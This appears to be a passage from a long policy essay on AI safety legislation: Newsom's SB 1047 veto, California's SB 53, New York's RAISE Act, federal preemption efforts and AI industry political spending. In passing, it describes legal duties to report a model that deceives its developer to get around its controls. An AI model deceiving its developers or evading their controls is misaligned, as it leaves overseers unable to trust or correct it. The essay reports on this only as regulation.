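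So the governor was not simply doing whatever technology companies told him. But many parents worry every day about children's use of social media, and hardly anyone thought about frontier models that often. Culpepper's argument about salience would have predicted both decisions.

### The state's dependence on technology

Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think Newsom was too close to the industry. He thought the governor understood that a healthy technology sector was good for the economy and helped pay for the state's social programmes. The consideration O'Boyle attributed to Newsom is almost exactly the unspoken pressure Lindblom described.

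Newsom's own words support this explanation best. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at the Salesforce conference in mid-September, and added that he felt a deep responsibility to address more extreme concerns about AI. In the veto message, he mentioned California's 32 leading companies before any of the bill's faults. The budget shortfall must have made him more careful with an industry that paid so much of the state's tax.

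Newsom also vetoed two bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles, one in 2023 and the other the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The Teamsters, a large and well-organised union, wanted both bills. If he had vetoed SB 1047 only because its beneficiaries were too scattered to put pressure on him, he should have found it harder to refuse the Teamsters. A strong preference for new technology, whether for its own sake or for the state's economy, explains all three vetoes.

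The fear of economic damage could influence Newsom even if it was inaccurate. On September 17, after he spoke publicly about the bill's chilling effect, its chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. The blogger at thezvi noted that the large AI companies' share prices did not move noticeably that day or on the first trading day after the veto. Investors apparently didn't think SB 1047 would cost those companies much. Share prices are little guide to the bill's effect on start-ups or on developers such as OpenAI that had no public shares, but they are evidence against the more dramatic predictions.

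### Ambition and party

Transformer argued that Newsom vetoed the bill because he wanted to be president and could not risk alienating wealthy Democrats. He may well have considered his future, but ambition could have led him to either decision. A governor seeking national office needs voters as well as donors, and every balanced poll found that more people supported the bill than opposed it. Ambition explains the veto only if he expected donors to remember the bill and voters to forget it. That was probably a safe assumption, but it doesn't show that he acted on it.

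Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday while San Francisco's football team was playing, and Ball suspected that he chose the time to avoid attention. The next day's deadline could instead explain the timing, since Newsom vetoed at least seven other Senate bills that Sunday.

The letters from Congress may have mattered more. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained of a weak "evidentiary basis", and the eight members had wanted more attention to deepfakes and misinformation. Newsom made similar points. Lofgren sat with him at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she wrote to him, though nobody has reported that they talked about the bill. She praised the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), repeating that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should make them. Newsom had accepted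 the first argument but explicitly rejected the second, which he would have had no reason to do in public if he were merely deferring to party leaders.

Their opposition probably still made the veto easier. Newsom could say that the party was divided and that some of its most experienced members on technology agreed with him. Otherwise, he would have been siding with technology companies against a Democratic legislature.

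### What could settle the question

Better evidence would have to come from inside the governor's office. If an early draft showed that Newsom's staff had recommended a veto on policy grounds in August, private calls in September would look less important. If his staff had recommended signing and he changed course after hearing from Conway or Kinney, the donor explanation would look much stronger. Phone logs and meeting calendars could show who reached him, but they wouldn't be enough to establish what persuaded him.

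In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom didn't mention offering any amendments while the bill was in the legislature. When he vetoed the second truck bill, he said that he had offered several and that its backers had not accepted them. A governor who wants a bill fixed usually has to say so before it passes, because afterwards he can only accept or reject it. The omission suggests that he had no version of SB 1047 in mind that he was eager to sign, but it doesn't show whether conviction, money or fear for the economy had put him off.

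### Why no override followed

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". In a statement released by Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". They could do little to reverse it, because the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the 54 needed for an override. Its 30 votes in the Senate were three more than needed.

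Sixteen Assembly seats had no recorded vote on the bill, so Wiener could have reached the override threshold there by winning six of them, without converting any opponents. He would also have had to keep everyone who voted for the bill in August, when supporting it did not yet mean defying the governor.

The legislature was never likely to override the veto. It had not overridden a governor since about 1980, during Jerry Brown's first period in office, although many vetoed bills had passed with large majorities. Legislators of the governor's party need his signature on their other bills and his cooperation on the budget, so even strong supporters of SB 1047 had reasons not to fight him over it. Legislators had also left Sacramento at the end of August, and many were campaigning for re-election. SB 1047 was the sixty-second item on the Senate's list of vetoes, and a senator who wanted to override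 its veto would have had to explain to the colleagues who sponsored the 61 bills ahead of it why those did not deserve an override too.

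## What California passed after the veto

Exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish and follow plans for preventing a catastrophe. It leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, both on outside auditors.

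### A narrower bill or a broader alliance

After the veto, the bill's supporters disagreed about what to try next. Some warned that the companies had rejected the mildest bill they would ever see, and that people hostile to the industry would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, a host of the effective altruist podcast 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large AI bill that would keep SB 1047's rules and add measures for unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation.

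Dean Ball thought this might well work, but hoped safety advocates wouldn't do it. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten reprints, he described most of them as friends of science and technology, and feared they would become a generic left-wing cause, allied with people who simply disliked AI. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules, and expected serious work on any one of them to produce something sensible.

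Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more open to the alliance, though uneasy about it. He had assumed that the left would never accept AI safety advocates as allies, but two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, had covered SB 1047 sympathetically. Socialists had suspected safety advocates of exaggerating the power of the industry's products to advertise them. Alexander thought the fight over the bill had shown that safety advocates would oppose technology companies when they had to.

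Unions have the members, staff and long relationships with legislators that the safety groups lacked, but every demand added on a union's behalf brings its own opponents. A smaller bill draws fewer opponents, but that is because it requires less.

The text of SB 53 followed Ball's advice fairly closely, while the coalition behind it looked a little like Wiblin's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the state labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, a council of ironworkers and several parents' groups among the supporters. Yet the bill did nothing about layoffs, deepfakes or children's use of chatbots. The clearest benefit for unions was three of the 14 seats on the group that would plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

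### The governor's expert group

The leaders of the expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Astral Codex Ten was too cynical when it expected nothing from the group and compared Newsom to O. J. Simpson promising to find the real killer. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June, and Wiener based his next bill on it.

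*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It was acceptable to both sides partly because the reviewers of its draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. Reviewing a draft isn't the same as endorsing it, but neither side could easily dismiss the report as the other's propaganda.

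The group supplied the analysis of AI's progress that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047, and its analysis mostly supported the bill's backers. Evidence that models could help novices with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons had grown since the veto, as had evidence about loss of control. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

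Experts still disagreed about whether large-scale harm was decades away or could come within months. Bommasani and colleagues treated this uncertainty as a reason to pass rules that would produce better evidence. They also argued that governments can have evidence of a harm before it happens, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This was a useful basis for a compromise because people who doubted the risk could accept a rule that mainly collected information, while those who feared it could hope that the information would justify stronger rules later.

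The group also noticed the problem that had weakened SB 1047's beneficiaries. Once companies have deployed AI widely, individuals can't opt out of its society-wide effects or protect themselves as they can by wearing a seat belt.

Its recommendations covered four subjects:

- **Transparency.** Developers know the most about their models but tell the public little. In a 2024 index of how much they disclose, major developers averaged 47 percent on risks and 31 percent on what they do to reduce them. The group wanted more disclosure about safety practices, security and testing before release. It also called assessment by independent outsiders "essential", and wanted legal protection for researchers who test models without a company's permission.
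- **Incident reporting.** Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government, and users could choose to. The definition should start narrow, because a flood of trivial reports would hide the important ones, and widen with experience.
- **Whistleblowers.** Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. A company might release a dangerous model in breach of its own policy without breaking any law, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of such risks too. It left open whether to protect contractors, which would improve accountability but cost more.
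- **Thresholds.** Legislators should choose a measure that suits their purpose, for instance revenue if they want to spare start-ups, or test results if they want to prevent misuse. A developer can estimate the computing it will need before training begins, whereas it learns a model's abilities only afterwards. Whatever the measure, the state should be able to replace it as the technology changes.

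### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces.

| Provision | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
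| Harm in question | Mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same, for large developers |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release while an unreasonable risk remains | No duty of care; a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
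| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk | Within 15 days, mostly for events that caused death or injury; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
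| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm; large developers only |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could change the computing threshold | The Department of Technology advises the legislature every year |
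| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | None |
| CalCompute | A plan by January 2026, if funded | A plan by January 2027, if funded |

Both columns list a safety plan, now called a "frontier AI framework", but the requirement in SB 53 is weaker. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a company's plan was too weak to count as reasonable care. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but lets the developer set the standard. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

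A developer may also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making an important change. The law therefore punishes a company that breaks a promise but not one that openly withdraws it. Public criticism may discourage companies from withdrawing promises, but only if people read a long technical document closely enough to notice.

The phrase "due care" remains in the legislature's opening findings, which impose no duties. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence under California's ordinary rules. If the company had published a framework and then ignored it, the framework might be useful evidence.

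If a foreign intelligence service stole the parameters of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, SB 1047 would have required the developer to report it within 72 hours. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. SB 53 makes one exception to requiring actual harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

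The penalties are much smaller. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing. The new maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large. But the Attorney General can seek a fine when a company fails to follow its framework, even if no harm has occurred. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must publish basic information about each model and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

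SB 53 also added reporting duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so a report published at release would come too late to warn anyone about the risks during that period.

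### Bargaining over SB 53

SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 to 0 in May 2025 and the Assembly privacy committee by 10 to 0. Legislators then narrowed it considerably. The Assembly committee says this was "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't say which group wanted each change.

The changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their whistleblower protection. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered. Most kinds of reportable incident now had to involve actual harm, and developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models they used internally.

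The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for these "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also wanted him to state in the bill that a developer wasn't responsible for a model that strangers had substantially modified. In 2024, open-weight developers had worried about being held responsible for such models.

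One complaint from associations that represent large technology companies was that SB 53 covered too few companies. They argued that small firms could build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They could quote the governor's experts, who had cautioned against general thresholds based on company size. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. The complaint also resembles what Stigler would have predicted, since the associations were asking the state to put the same duties on their members' smaller rivals. They may have sincerely wanted a more consistent law, or expected a broader bill to attract more opponents. Anthropic, which expected to be covered, praised the exemption for smaller companies.

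In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the version legislators voted on in September.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 Assembly members voting for the narrower bill, SB 53, on September 12, compared with 48 for SB 1047. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, nearly the same as its 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Either bill would have become law with the governor's signature.

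Newsom now presented safety rules as good for the state's economy. The California Governor's Office titled its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### Fewer opponents than in 2024

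By September 2025 the Assembly committee listed 54 organisations in support of the bill, counting Encode once although it appears under three names. Five organisations opposed the bill and four more opposed it unless amended, so supporters outnumbered opponents by six to one. At the end of August 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

Most of this reversal came from opponents staying away. The list of supporters had 39 names in June 2024 and had since grown by less than half, while the opposing campaign, which once claimed more than 150 organisations and individuals, had shrunk to nine groups. SB 53 gave most of the other opponents little reason to return. It had no shutdown rule to alarm people who published open-weight models, and it would have placed no duties on a start-up that adapted somebody else's model.

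The supporters' list is also weak evidence of a popular movement. Many of the supporters are small organisations that work full time on AI risk, such as Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory. The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The University of California also joined the list, although many of its academics had opposed SB 1047. The university was the preferred home for CalCompute, and the new bill would let it accept private donations for the project.

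Anthropic, the only leading developer on the list, this time asked legislators to pass the bill. Its letter contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The text now included several changes Anthropic had requested without success in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports.

OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither side, but that doesn't prove they were neutral. Zeff reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against SB 53 because they preferred uniform federal rules.

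### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode's work on SB 53 also came up in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Musk had sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his challenge to its restructuring. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised it. Zeff reported that OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and that it also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

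Nathan Calvin, who had helped write SB 1047 for the Action Fund and was by then Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext. He thought the company wanted to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind all of them.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that several groups had come out against its restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

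Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, because Encode had taken his side in court and a secret arrangement between them could have mattered to the case. The explanation is much weaker for the questions about SB 53, because Encode had an obvious reason to support a bill it had sponsored, whoever its donors were. Neither account proves what OpenAI intended.

Whatever the motive, a demand like this takes a far larger share of a small non-profit's budget than of OpenAI's. People who might face legal bills and a search through their private messages have one more reason to leave advocacy to someone else.

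### The first months of enforcement

No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public in the nine months after it took effect in January 2026. That may mean companies obeyed it, nobody detected their violations, or the Attorney General is still investigating. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the law exempts incident reports and whistleblower complaints from public records requests. The first official summaries, with the details removed, are due in January 2027.

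Enforcement also needs staff. Before SB 53 passed, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't do the work without extra money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. A handful of lawyers and analysts would have to judge whether some of the world's richest companies had followed their own technical plans. They would depend heavily on employees to report problems, and SB 53 gives special protection to fewer employees than SB 1047 would have. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation.

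### SB 813 and AB 1405

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that returned to the subject of outside audits. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to approve and regulate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to judge the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what an organisation must show to qualify. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who are expected to be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

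Both laws regulate auditors, but they don't appear to bring back SB 1047's requirement that developers hire one every year, so audits are presumably optional. This may explain why two leading developers could support the laws, since a company can benefit from a voluntary certificate if it expects to earn one and loses little if it doesn't apply.

There is still a good case for starting with the auditors. Hardly anyone had experience auditing a frontier model when SB 1047's audits would have begun. If the agency sets demanding criteria, the state will have qualified auditors before it requires anyone to use them.

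State approval risks making weak audits look respectable. A developer that can choose and pay its auditor, or avoid audits altogether, has some power over an auditor who wants more work. A certificate from a lenient auditor could create the "false sense of security" that Newsom feared from SB 1047.

### Whether the veto delayed the bill or weakened it

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that the veto did little more than delay California's rules by a year. Large developers must now write, publish and follow safety plans. The state receives incident reports, and some employees are protected when they report dangers. SB 53 preserves most of what Anthropic had called SB 1047's "safety core", although it gives companies only a weak reason to make their plans effective.

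The less favourable reading is that industry kept out the provisions that would have burdened it. Nearly all of the dropped provisions would have let a judge, an outside auditor or a state agency decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. Even the bill's supporters described what remained as undemanding. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. The Secure AI Project and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

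Such a rule can still be worth having. Anthropic argued that without one, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclose less. But SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, so it does more to keep companies honest about their safety practices than to keep them from lowering their standards.

The removal of the audit requirement is the clearest evidence of industry's influence. The governor's experts wanted independent assessment, and the Assembly committee had approved a bill that required it, but legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents. In the same round of bargaining, they reduced the penalty and removed protection for contractors.

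The removal of the duty of care and the shutdown rule is harder to attribute. The committee doesn't list them among the provisions legislators removed in 2025, so Wiener had evidently given them up earlier. The experts had recommended neither, and he needed the signature of a governor who had already rejected both with his veto, so opponents didn't have to defeat them again.

The veto mostly delayed disclosure requirements. The companies have so far avoided most of the liability and outside inspection that SB 1047 would have imposed. That could change if legislators require large developers to use the auditors approved under SB 813. The criteria for those auditors aren't due until 2028, so compulsory audits by them would probably begin at least two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

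## How the contest spread to New York, Congress and elections

After California settled on SB 53, New York's governor rewrote her state's stronger bill to resemble it, as industry groups had urged. Industry has so far failed to get Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2026 the sponsor of New York's law lost a congressional primary on which both sides of the AI debate had spent millions of dollars. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress that November.

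### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, which SB 53 left out.

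New York's RAISE Act addressed two of the complaints about SB 1047. Newsom had objected that small models could be as dangerous as large ones. The RAISE Act covered models that cost as little as $5 million if they were trained to imitate a frontier model, but only if their developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Open-weight developers had feared being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Under the RAISE Act, harm caused by someone else counted against the developer only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

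The bill had no shutdown rule, and legislators had already dropped outside audits before passing it.

A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and use the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass in a second bill after the governor signs the original. No law forces legislators to keep the deal, but none have tested what would happen if they broke it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul had demanded such changes to about one in seven of the bills she received.

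Opponents who had lost in the legislature therefore had six more months to lobby, and only Governor Hochul left to persuade. Unlike Newsom, who could only sign or veto SB 1047, Hochul could write her own version and offer it to sponsors who feared a veto.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) first reported. Legislators won a few concessions, and she signed the original bill on December 19. The agreed replacement, New York State Senate bill S8828, became law on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

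| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | A detailed account of how the developer handles ten subjects |
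| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that caused death or injury |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Attorney General and a new office that developers pay for |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

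The change from training costs to revenue matters for companies that raise money from investors but have little to sell. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, is thought to be one of them. It could train a very powerful model and still escape most of the duties in the final law.

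San Francisco Public Press reported that the new version turned an early warning system into a record of disasters, because companies would have to report incidents only after somebody had been hurt. This is nearly right, though the law copies SB 53's exception for models that deceive their developers, which companies must report even if nobody is hurt. The theft of a model's parameters now has to be reported only if it leads to death or injury. Gounardes's office said it had written the original provision to close that loophole in California's law.

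The provisions legislators won back have some value. Companies have three days to report incidents in New York, while in California they have 15 days for most incidents. New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can charge developers for its running costs, so it will be less exposed to budget cuts than California's enforcers. It resembles the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had given up in August 2024. Bores told City & State that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

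### Who wanted the changes

Several of the groups that had fought SB 1047 also fought the New York bill. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign for a veto. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

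The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to campaign through petitions and social media. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising. Google users saw its advertisements against the RAISE Act more than six million times, and some of its Facebook advertisements offered a form letter to send to the governor. These sums are modest by the standards of American politics and far less than the industry later spent on elections.

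Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some had replied in detail. He said venture capital groups in California had not offered specific changes and later spent money trying to kill the bill. Wiener had made the same complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in 2024.

Supporters led on almost every measure of opinion. Polls found 84 percent of New Yorkers in favour, although the results of such polls depend heavily on wording, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received backed the bill. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it without changes, according to a report collected by The Tech Oversight Project, but she rewrote it.

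Her stated reason was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This objection has some merit, because the original relied on words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" and left courts to work out what they required. Matching rules in two states are also cheaper to comply with than different ones. Neither argument explains why the penalties had to fall by 90 percent.

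Both sides helped Hochul raise money. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, and Tech:NYC, an industry association, helped her raise funds while she was considering the bill. Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for her in October that brought in nearly $250,000. It is therefore hard to tell from donations alone which side should have won.

A representative of Tech:NYC had said that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, and The American Prospect observed that Hochul's proposed substitute did. She may have come to prefer California's approach on her own. Gounardes said in January that her office had insisted on it and that he "could not get them to see our point of view". He also described heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

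California's compromise, SB 53, had made it much easier for Hochul to choose a weaker bill. Before SB 53, a governor who disliked a strict bill had to veto it and explain why, as Newsom did. Hochul could instead sign a weaker one that another Democratic governor had already called a model for the country. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result.

### Illinois and the advantage of fifty states

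Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Legislators had removed that requirement from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers generally sell the same models throughout the country, so Californians and New Yorkers should also learn something about the models they use from an Illinois audit.

Supporters of regulation have an important advantage, because they can lose in most states and still get much of what they want. Suppose that each of the 50 states has a 10 percent chance of passing a strict law and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 percent. If lobbying by developers cuts each state's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance is still 64 percent.

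States influence one another, though, and New York shows that a weak law can spread as easily as a strict one. The sponsors also have to find money and staff for each new campaign, while the large developers can afford lobbyists in many state capitals. Even so, a company that expects to face strict bills every year has a reason to want a single federal law to end them.

### Attempts to override the states

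There are other good reasons to prefer a federal law. An AI catastrophe might hurt people all over the country, and Congress represents all of them. Companies also complain, fairly, about having to meet many different sets of rules for one product. Bores and Gounardes agreed that federal rules would be better, but Gounardes objected that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag".

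The proposals since 2025 have differed greatly in what the states would lose and what Congress would put in its place.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on AI laws | None on AI safety |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal funding | None on AI safety |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Overrides only state rules that conflict with it | Political-bias audits and online protection of children |
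| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about how companies build AI | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Overrides only weaker state laws | More incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build AI |

The 2025 moratorium offered the least in return. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* cites a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing for it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

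Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, with support from Democrats such as Maria Cantwell of Washington. State attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors had objected to states losing their power to legislate. Child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium, as did musicians, who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices.

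Hardly any of these groups had campaigned for SB 1047. The moratorium brought them together because it threatened nearly every kind of state AI law, including the ones each of them cared about. This is consistent with Olson's theory, since a parents' organisation with a children's safety law to defend, or a governor with powers to protect, has a definite stake and an existing staff. People worried about frontier models benefited from a defence that others had organised for their own reasons.

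A second attempt, which supporters attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

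A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can sue and make a governor consider what her state might lose. The order did not stop New York or Illinois. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

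### A federal bargain with something to offer

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that was a more serious offer. States would have kept their laws on privacy, civil rights and labour and their power to regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not have regulated how companies build it. In theory, this would have split the 2025 coalition, because musicians and child-safety groups could have kept most of what they had been defending.

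In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish and follow safety plans, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft therefore had stricter penalties than SB 53 and stricter audit requirements than SB 1047.

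Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft federal AI bill within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

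Their caution is understandable. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", and critics could not tell how this differed from abolishing them. The audit rules would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. Enforcement would have rested with a small office in the Commerce Department, a department that Trump had told to punish states for their AI laws. If the office had done little, the states would have had to wait out the three years, a long time in AI, before they could step in.

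But rejecting the draft also had a drawback, because Illinois is the only state that requires audits, and the New York and California laws let developers set their own standards. A supporter of SB 1047 who trusted the federal government to enforce the draft could sensibly have accepted it, and much of the disagreement was about whether the government could be trusted to do so.

Large technology companies were lobbying harder for a federal standard by then. At a panel in May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, which had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, gave one reason for haste. He said each new state law makes preemption more difficult, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Unlike a failed bill, an enacted law will be defended by the legislature that passed it and any office that has hired staff to enforce it.

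### The super PACs

In the summer of 2025, some of the same companies and investors began putting money into elections, mainly through a super PAC. This is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, the best-known group, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Other donors include Brockman's wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The group raised $50 million in late 2025, according to federal election filings reported by San Francisco Public Press. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

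Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to support California candidates friendly to technology companies. That is about six times what Google reported spending on lobbying in Sacramento in its record quarter of 2024.

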